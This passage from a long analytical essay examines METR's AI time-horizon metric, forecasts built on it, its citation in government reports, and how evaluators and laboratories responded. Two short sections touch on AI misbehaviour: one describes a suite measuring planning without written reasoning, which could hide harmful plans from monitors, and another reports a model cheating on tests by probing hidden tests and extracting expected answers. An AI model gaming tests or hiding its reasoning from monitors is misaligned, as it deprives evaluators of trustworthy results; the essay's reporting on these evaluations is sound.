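In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of the model. titotal objected that the shrinking curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The formula confirms this, because the limit *d*/(1 − *r*) does not contain the starting horizon. The measured horizon therefore does not affect the final date, although it appears to anchor the forecast. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, models with horizons of 16 seconds and 16 hours would both reach infinity in 36 months. titotal also objected that the curve matched past data poorly when run backwards, and that the graph the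 authors had publicised did not come from their model.

Lifland conceded the last point in a forum thread started by tdko. The plotted curve was a simplified version of the model, as its caption stated, but he apologised and accepted that readers could reasonably judge the authors by it. He also said that correcting an error in how the model handled research speed-ups made its fit to past data much better and its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse. He thought GPT-5's results did not strongly contradict the model's central path to superhuman coders in March 2027.

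That defence shows that superhuman coders were still possible in 2027, but it is little evidence that they were likely. Lifland compared GPT-5 with simulated paths that he had selected because their doubling times shrank and they reached superhuman coders in 2027. A model that produces many different paths will usually produce some that pass near any new data point. Lifland acknowledged that the fit of a later version might depend on which paths one selects.

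### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when programming will be fully automated by an "automated coder". AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The new model put the milestone about three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed much of the delay to lower expectations of how much AI speeds up research before programming is fully automated. This part of the change came from the group's assumptions about research rather than from METR's measurements.

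News reports treated the new date as a dramatic retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* by tracing their past estimates, which had changed gradually. Lifland's median was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, so part of the apparent retreat was the difference between the scenario's date and its authors' median forecasts.

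The next update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. METR had replaced its task suite, which shortened its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. If horizons grow at a simple exponential rate from Claude Opus 4.5's level, that revision alone brings forward the date of reaching 2,000 hours by about ten months. The revision could therefore account for more than half of Kokotajlo's shift.

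During 2026 the forecasters also cut the horizon they required for an automated coder from three years to one. On the same simple path, this removes 1.6 doublings and brings the forecast date forward by about seven months, even if no measured horizon improves. These figures are rough estimates, not the group's own, and both effects would be smaller if doubling times get shorter. Even so, a one-year change in the forecast date doesn't necessarily mean that models improved faster than expected.

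The new model connects horizons to dates through effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters use METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires. This August update brought their dates forward only slightly. It also added evidence from uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) and AI companies' revenue, neither of which depends on METR's tasks. The forecasters said these additions made them somewhat more confident. METR's February report had already noted a METR researcher's simplified version of the model, which extrapolates the speed-up in research labour directly.

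METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also centres on uplift. Mowshowitz writes that the study led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and that a naive extrapolation from it puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR was more cautious. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

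The most important parameter in the AI Futures model sets how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, and METR's data still barely constrain it. Depending on its value, the model's date for the first automated coder ranges from 2028 to 2050, and values that make doublings progressively harder can push the date back indefinitely. With one forecaster's other settings as they stood before the 2026 updates, purely exponential growth gives 2035. Existing measurements cannot show which value is right, because the values concern task lengths that models have not reached.

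### What a year-long horizon would mean

The choice of target horizon can affect a forecast as much as the data. In the table, raising the target from one month to ten years delays the forecast date by 25 months at the fast rate and 48 months at the slow one. Forecasters disagree about the target partly because nobody knows what a model with a one-year horizon could do.

METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. An engineer on a year-long project asks colleagues why an earlier design failed, hears from customers who have changed their minds, and gets corrections from a manager. A one-year horizon could mean that the model can replace an engineer who gets the usual feedback, or that it can finish the project without any. METR's suites contain no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so their results can't show which reading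 is right. Marcus adds that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects lasting months or years, so tasks of a day or two leave out much of the work.

A forecaster can allow for this gap by choosing a longer target. If a model needs a three-year horizon on clean tasks to do one year of real work, the extra 1.6 doublings add less than six months at the fast rate. Naam credits *AI 2027* with recognising that benchmark and real task lengths might differ considerably. He also starts from a much shorter horizon, 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's research tasks. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 12.9 doublings, or 46 months at the fast rate, which is a year longer than when starting from METR's figure for Mythos Preview.

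These allowances work only if real-world horizons double as fast as METR's. Second Thoughts draws a comparison with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but have fallen more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors. If AI likewise improves more slowly at collaborative work than at programming puzzles, the forecast needs a different doubling time as well as a longer target.

Predicting economic effects requires further assumptions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extrapolates horizons at one doubling every 129 days to study whether companies will stop buying software and have agents build it. It separates four linked questions: what agents can do, whether people build more software, whether that software competes with paid products, and whether customers switch. Agents' abilities and public software creation grew quickly, but purchased software's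 share of US investment still rose. In a survey, 32% of organisations said they had forgone at least one purchase because they could build the software with agents. The researchers therefore call their projections an extrapolation and decline to forecast when customers will switch.

Similarly, a longer horizon does not necessarily mean faster AI research. Doubling a model's horizon need not halve the human work that remains, because a more capable agent may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Horizons also leave out the time people spend instructing agents and checking their work, which helps explain why uplift data appeals to forecasters.

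The AI Futures Project nevertheless called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a judgement that Witkin quotes and disputes. The other methods also have faults, since revenue depends on prices and competition, and productivity surveys depend on employees' impressions. The assumption behind a horizon-based forecast is at least explicit, so a critic can replace a three-year target horizon with a ten-year one and recalculate the date.

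### If computing power grows more slowly

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that the computing power used to train AI models had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons. If horizons depend on computing power, they will grow more slowly once AI companies can no longer afford such increases. The post's author thinks that continuing the expansion after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

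A slowdown delays distant targets most. If horizons double every 3.6 months for a year from May 2026 and every 7.2 months after that, they would reach 2,000 hours after about 38 months instead of 25, and 6,000 hours after about 50 months instead of 31. A one-month horizon would arrive after about 12 months with or without the slowdown, so a correct forecast of that date would be little evidence that the later forecasts are right.

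The same post describes a limit that could arrive sooner. It suggests that laboratories sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 by devoting more of their compute to reinforcement learning. The amount was small at first, so they could multiply it without a comparable rise in total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total does.

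The post also argues against the pessimistic reading of the compute data. Horizon growth accelerated in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in total compute, so the two may be less closely linked than the historical averages suggest. The acceleration at Anthropic supports this, since METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

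Others attribute more of the acceleration to spending. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and left open how much came from AI. The two findings may be compatible, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster. If Imas and Garicano are right, budget limits could still slow progress at Anthropic.

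The AI Futures model already accounts for some of this objection. In a comment on its forecasts, the AI Futures Project says that growth in compute and human research labour slows in later years, which makes late dates more uncertain than early ones. If the automated coder does not arrive during the rapid expansion of the late 2020s, the wait could be much longer than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

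### If long tasks become too expensive

Toby Ord has argued that recent progress came mainly from inference scaling, which means letting a model generate more text as it works on each problem. Training is a single large expense, but a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If longer horizons depend on ever more inference, agents may eventually cost more than the people they would replace. Growth would then soon return to its pre-2024 pace, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, which also cites a response by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

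An ordinary horizon cannot settle this dispute, because METR counts a success whether the agent spent five dollars or five thousand. METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. This horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and the agent is better value only on smaller budgets.

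METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

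The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of a person's work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. The best agents were therefore worth using for small improvements, but people were the better investment for larger ones. METR stressed that its estimate of human costs was very uncertain, and one contest cannot represent AI research as a whole. Still, the result supports the concern about cost, because agents fell behind people as budgets grew, and a year-long project needs a large budget.

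However, the limit that cost places on horizons is not permanent. The two older models achieved nothing at any level of spending, whereas the newer ones made real improvements within the same spending limit. If a later model achieves the same result with fewer tokens or at a lower price per token, the expenditure horizon grows even if the ordinary horizon does not. A forecast of when companies will use agents for long projects should therefore extrapolate the expenditure horizon, but METR has too few measurements of it to fit a trend.

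### Forecasts against outcomes

The curve published with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and a commenter in the thread started by tdko thought it unlikely that any model would reach eight times that length within the year. None of the models METR measured did. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes in November, three doublings short of four hours.

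Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, close to four hours, although Naam's chart shows it at four. The published curve was already far higher by then, and according to Naam it implied that models would complete tasks lasting months by November 2026. Even if the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after May, it would have reached only about ten hours by November. The curve was therefore much too steep, even though horizons grew faster than METR's original trend.

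*AI 2027* did better on the speed of research. METR estimates that research at Anthropic has accelerated roughly twofold, which Mowshowitz judges to be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If both comparisons are right, AI began to speed up research substantially at shorter horizons than the scenario assumed. That would be a good reason to lower the target horizon, as the AI Futures forecasters have done, but much of the evidence for the acceleration remains redacted.

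More cautious forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast horizons would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median answers were 3 to 3.5 hours. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours more than seven months early. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 12 hours by the end of the year.

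*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar experience. In January 2026 the forecaster predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months for another ten months, it would reach about 80 hours, twice the forecaster's 80th percentile. The comparison is uncertain because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

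Predictions of an early plateau have failed so far. In the 2025 thread, the commenter Cole Wyeth expected models to fall behind even the slower, seven-month trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. On that trend, a model starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would reach 12 hours in spring 2027, but Opus 4.6 reached that level in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slowdown in 2026, but METR's November estimate did not show one. That estimate combines models from several years, so it could miss a recent slowdown. The post also forecast a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027, which can only be checked against models that companies have yet to release.

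## Citing horizons in government and international reports

Several reports written for governments use METR's trend to describe how fast AI is improving, and a US senator has cited it in a speech. In each case the figure is background, and no rule or budget in these documents depends on a time horizon.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the International AI Safety Report to give policymakers a shared summary of research on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

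The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best 50% horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year. These figures are the times humans take to complete software engineering and reasoning tasks. According to the update, AI systems might be improving at similar rates in computer use and self-driving, but they did worse there and the evidence was less robust.

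The full edition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, uses the 80% horizon as its main figure. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" (four times out of five) complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. If this length kept doubling every seven months, agents would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They warned that 80% success is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and noted that METR's tasks lack messy features such as incomplete information.

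The 80% horizon was the more cautious choice, but the projection was too slow. At seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 25 minutes to three hours in spring 2027, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours in May 2026. Seven months is METR's average doubling time since 2019, but the October figures already implied a doubling about every four months. The passage on 2030 also omits Kwa and colleagues' caution that growth may have sped up since 2024.

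A technical supplement to the February edition describes the horizon less carefully, as the "maximum solvable task duration", and claims that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. On a curve as steep as the one METR published for GPT-5, such a model would still succeed on about 40% of four-hour tasks. A policymaker who reads the horizon as a maximum will be surprised when a model completes a much longer task.

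The February edition also includes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that describe AI systems partly by how long their tasks would take people. Systems do tasks that take hours if progress stalls, and many professional tasks that take a month if it continues. Extending GPT-5's 80% horizon with a doubling every seven months gives about two working weeks at the start of 2030 and six at the end, so a month is consistent with the trend. However, the trend comes from well-specified software tasks, and the scenario applies it to professional work on computers in general.

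### Measuring cyber horizons in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has also measured horizons itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, applies METR's method to cybersecurity tasks. The institute found that the 50% horizon on these tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth was probably at least that fast. The human completion times were all experts' estimates.

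The UK AI Security Institute described a revised method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system, for example by reverse engineering a program. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates that, with this token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

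The token cap makes models easier to compare. Without it, the newest ones solve so many tasks that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. But the cap also understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain the most from extra tokens. The institute therefore probably underestimates how fast horizons are growing.

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. The institute calls the change an acceleration, but the earlier trend seems to start in early 2023, while the later one starts with the first reasoning models. METR's doubling time also gets shorter when the fit starts later. The two estimates therefore do not show that progress sped up between November and February. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months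 when any single model is left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The margin is unclear because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the cap. The institute could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

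The institute also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for models from o1-preview onward and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. This is some evidence that the fast growth is not due only to METR's choice of tasks. The agreement is less informative about real attacks, because the institute's tasks, like METR's, are self-contained.

The institute's two "cyber ranges" are somewhat more realistic. They simulate attacks on small company networks in which the attacker already has access and nobody defends the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute does not calculate a time horizon from the ranges because there are only two.

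The institute concluded from this evidence that organisations should invest in basic security now. It added that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular level of ability, or how well it would do against defended systems.

### Two growth rates in one planning document

In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sets out five scenarios for testing government policies. The office writes in the introduction that the length of software tasks leading models complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It gives the main caveats in one sentence: the benchmark is task-specific, measures only partial reliability, and does not imply the same autonomy in real-world domains.

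An annex omits most of them. In it, the office writes that the ability to complete long, complex tasks is doubling about every seven months "across many domains", but gives no success rate. It does warn that progress may slow if growth in computing power slows.

The two passages also imply very different growth rates. The introduction's increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is about 7.5 doublings, or one every three months. At that rate, horizons grow about 15-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the annex's rate of one doubling every seven months. Neither passage explains that the slower rate is an average since 2019. A department that bases its plans on the annex would expect much slower progress than one that uses the introduction.

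Human working time also helps to define the scenarios. If progress slows, AI completes tasks in fields such as software that would take an experienced person days. If progress continues, the tasks AI completes would take that person a month or longer. If progress accelerates dramatically, AI can pursue goals over any length of time. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

### Sanders and Bengio

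On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that, according to METR, the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. He did not mention software or a success rate, or explain that length means the time a task takes a human (Congressional Record, 2026), so a listener could easily have thought he meant how long an AI system can run.

Sanders used the figure to argue that AI was moving too fast for Congress. He also cited the roughly $670 billion that four companies were spending on data centres that year, and warned of job losses, harm to children and loss of human control. He then announced a bill to ban new AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". He did not mention that the figure covered software tasks, which made the progress sound broader than METR had shown. But the figure understated the recent pace, because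 METR had estimated a month earlier that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

Sanders had endorsed a ban in December, before he gave the speech, citing AI's unregulated growth and its effects on jobs and children, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) followed in March. According to its title, the bill would halt construction until new legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI, so the pause would not end at any particular horizon. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

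Bengio has used the horizon to argue for better oversight. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which he wrote with Clare and Prunkl in October 2025, reported that the 50%-reliability horizon on software engineering and related research tasks had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The three writers concluded that a yearly report was too slow, and asked whether society would become better able to evaluate and govern AI. They did not call for a slowdown in that article.

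Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to prompt advocacy for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, and name Sanders and Bengio. The speech and the article support a weaker claim. Sanders used the chart to support a measure he had already endorsed, although he may have known of the chart before he endorsed the measure. Bengio used it to argue for better evaluation and governance.

### Which caveats survive

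Shorter texts that repeat a figure tend to omit its caveats. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the caption to the cyber chart specifies a 50% chance of success, and the text describes eight months as an upper bound. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, keeps "some cyber tasks" and "roughly" but omits both of those details from its line on the pace of change. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeats the projection for 2027 and its limitation to certain software tasks, but gives no success rate.

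The table compares how each document presents the figure:

| Document | Figure cited | Success rate | Limited scope stated? | Interval given? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 update | 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | 50% | Yes, software and reasoning | No | Agents are becoming more autonomous |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 article | 40 minutes to over 2 hours in 2025 | 50% | Yes, software and related research | No | Evaluation and governance must keep up |
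| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Doubling every 8 months | 50% | Yes, cyber | No, but calls it an upper bound | AI is improving rapidly |
| UK government, December 2025 press release | Doubling every 8 months | None | Yes, "some cyber tasks" | No | AI is improving rapidly |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 edition | 30 minutes, doubling every 7 months | 80%, with 50% figures elsewhere | Yes, software | No | Governments should plan for several scenarios |
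| Congressional Record, February 2026 (Sanders) | Doubling every 7 months | None | No | No | Congress should halt new data centres |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months, then faster | 80% | Yes, cyber | Yes, for each model's horizon | Organisations should invest in security now |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 4 minutes to 12 hours; doubling every 7 months in an annex | About 50%; none in the annex | Yes, software; "many domains" in the annex | No | Departments should test policies against five scenarios |

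Most of these documents mention the metric's limited scope, and the longer ones give the success rate, but almost none gives the confidence interval. This omission matters most for the 12-hour figure in *AI Scenarios 2030*, because METR's interval for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. None of the passages that cite METR mentions that the people it timed were new to the code.

Omitting a caveat can make AI look either more or less impressive. A reader who does not know that eight months was an upper bound, or that METR's trend may have sped up in 2024, will probably underestimate how quickly AI will progress.

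The documents are also not fully independent of one another. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and worked with the Government Office for Science on its scenarios. Apart from the institute's cyber measurements, the documents mostly repeat METR's results, so their agreement adds little evidence that those results are right.

### Why no rule depends on a horizon

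The purpose of these documents largely explains the absence of rules. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence, and the Government Office for Science labels its scenarios "not a statement of government policy". The closest link to action is at the UK institute, which tracks cyber progress to inform how governments prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Governments can use METR's tools as well as its figures. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR released its evaluation platform, Hawk, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

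Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a busy policymaker who could follow only one indicator should arguably choose METR's chart. Steinhardt compares the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy. Nguyen and Fithian, who cite this comparison, point out that the Keeling Curve measures a physical quantity directly, whereas a horizon is a statistical estimate. Bengio and colleagues recommend watching several indicators, including tests on real-world tasks and the pace of new algorithms. That is better advice, because METR's chart alone cannot show whether progress on its tasks carries over to other work.

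The UK institute's experience also shows how quickly a plan based on a doubling time could become outdated. The cyber horizon grows eightfold in two years if it doubles every 8 months, but about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A legal threshold in hours would have to specify the token limit, because the institute can sometimes calculate a model's cyber horizon with its token cap but not without it.

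## What the metric changed in the work of evaluators and laboratories

Governments have quoted METR's figures without tying any rule to them. Evaluators and laboratories could respond more directly, because they decide what to test and what to train. There is plenty of public evidence that researchers adopted METR's unit and built on its tests, some that evaluators changed what they measure, and very little that laboratories changed what they build. Quoting a horizon is weak evidence that the metric changed anyone's work, because it takes little effort. Building a new test in the same unit takes more commitment, and changing what an institution routinely measures takes more still. The best evidence would be a laboratory that trained a model differently in order to raise its horizon.

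### Human time as a shared unit

Epoch AI lists METR's horizons among the benchmarks it tracks, and copies the values directly from METR. This spreads the numbers without checking them.

Academic authors now treat the time horizon as a standard term. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It defines a task's own horizon as the number of steps the task requires, and keeps "time horizon" for METR's measure in human time. It describes the growth in time horizons as "measured and reported" but does not call it a law, because researchers still dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier work. In most of the survey's categories, 58% to 77% of the papers date from 2026 alone, so interest in long tasks grew quickly after METR's chart appeared. The chart may not have caused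 that growth, since the collection starts in 2024, before the chart existed, and agents that had become useful would have attracted researchers anyway.

According to Naam, OpenAI and Google sort their agents' internal tasks by how long a person would need to do them. This resembles METR's format, although managers were estimating jobs in hours long before METR did. The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an evaluator changing what it measures. It timed experts on its own cybersecurity tasks so that it could calculate time horizons.

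Nguyen and Fithian generalise METR's idea under the name "capability anchoring". They first estimate how difficult each task is and how able each model is, using only the record of successes and failures, and then fit a curve that relates difficulty to some outside property of the tasks, such as human time. A model's score is the value of that property at which it has a 50% chance of success. The Lexile Framework had earlier done something similar for reading, by tying test scores to the difficulty of texts. Nguyen and Fithian think the approach could help track progress in robotics, but that human time may not be the best property to use there. Human time is a poor choice wherever it does not predict success, and Mertens and colleagues found that it predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

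### Other people's horizons

The Think Fast suite measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, so a model that can plan without writing anything down could hide a harmful plan from them. The suite combines 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require a single-token answer. As in METR's method, the horizon comes from a logistic curve of success against the time humans take. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of 3 minutes on the suite, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

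The suite could barely measure GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the usual fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every task in them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

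That figure depends heavily on the invented failures. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median estimate was 1.1 hours, and with twenty it was 16 minutes. A critic replied that Astra might well succeed on 60% of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The raw scores are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average gain was almost 20 percentage points. It can clearly do more without written reasoning than its predecessor, but the improvement on this suite can't be converted into minutes with any confidence.

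In early 2026, time horizons based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, but were almost four times as long as METR's. Two evaluators can therefore agree on the pace of progress but disagree widely about how long a task a model can do.

Some people have tried to predict METR's results before METR publishes them. In February 2026 a forecaster extended the Epoch Capabilities Index with newer tests, used ten benchmarks to give each model a single ability score, and fitted a line relating that score to the logarithm of METR's horizons for eight models. After allowing for the possibility that companies publish only their best results, the forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, which changed the estimated difficulty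 of two benchmarks enough to put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and the forecaster's guess was well inside METR's interval.

Other researchers have used METR's tasks to study new questions. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for kinds of task at which AI is unusually good compared with people. Its author chose the features to test in advance and found small effects with wide intervals. The one result in the expected direction, for tasks that need only known approaches, was barely significant on one of the measures. The author still believes that such kinds of task exist and suspects that they are easier to see outside METR's suite. METR's tasks are convenient to use because the data are public, but nearly all of them are technical, so they are unlikely to reveal differences between technical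 and other work.

### Whether laboratories compete for horizon scores

In the New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted, Kevin Roose wrote that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". He added that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". He cited no document or employee for either statement.

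The lead on METR's chart alternated between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to METR's update log, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max joined the chart in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Each had the longest horizon up to that point. Competition over scores would produce this pattern, but so would competition for the same customers.

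Laboratories openly compete on another ranking, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Steinhardt (2026) observes that they feature their positions on it prominently in official announcements. Steinhardt, who works on AI evaluation at the research group Transluce, gives this as an example of measurement changing incentives, and discusses METR's horizons separately as an example of measurement helping people decide on a strategy. OpenAI's system cards gave METR's estimates much less prominence. A system card is not an advertisement, so this does not rule out a rivalry over METR's estimates, but a company determined to lead on them would have had reason to publicize its results more.

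The timing is also evidence that the chart was not the original cause. Laboratories had been training models to carry out long sequences of actions since 2024, and METR did not publish its chart until March 2025.

Commercial demand would have pushed laboratories in the same direction. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which relays a CNN report, describes OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as racing to build agents for real-world tasks. OpenAI made its own benchmark by surveying about 4,000 people on what they wanted from an AI assistant, then having about 100 users write tasks, such as finding a kindergarten after a move, and the criteria for marking them. Overall scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for Astra. The reported scores are percentages, not hours of human work, so OpenAI evidently has reasons to improve its agents that are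 independent of METR's chart.

The same report notes that laboratories use standard evaluations to train and optimise their models, which makes some training towards METR-like tasks plausible. An internal target stated in hours would be much better evidence, as would a model that did far better on METR's existing tasks than on newly written ones of the same kind and length. Without such evidence, Roose's statement is best read as a reporter's impression of the industry.

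### Waiting for METR

Steinhardt writes that METR often spends months of staff time on a single suite. METR's staff is small, and many readers wanted its results within days of each model release.

The wait for an estimate depended partly on whether METR had access to the model before its release. METR published its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a day earlier, but METR did not add it to the chart until 3 February 2026, 11 weeks later. The delay for GPT-5.3-Codex was 15 days.

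A much longer gap followed. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and METR did not introduce TH2 until 20 November. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they became about three and a half times as long during the gap. Astra's release in that period is one reason people turned to substitutes.

The chart also covers some developers better than others. All the models METR added from February to May 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the last Chinese model in its log is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. These choices may suit METR's purpose, since it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but they make the chart less reliable for comparing countries, or open models with closed ones. *How to game the METR plot* had already warned against both comparisons because so few tasks determined the leading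 horizons.

### The terms of access

METR needs the laboratories' cooperation to test models before release, and the laboratories set conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before it was published (METR, 2026). In return, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning, which it does not normally show to users.

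The approval did not stop METR from reporting that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Readers still can't tell whether OpenAI asked for anything else to be left out.

METR had different terms for its study of AI development at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right in the published study, so readers can allow for what is missing when they judge the conclusions. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared a lot more with METR than METR had expected.

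A second independent evaluator with similar access would help more than better terms for METR. It could reach a different conclusion from the same confidential evidence, and a laboratory that cooperated with only one evaluator would have less influence over the public record.

### Automatic scoring and neglected risks

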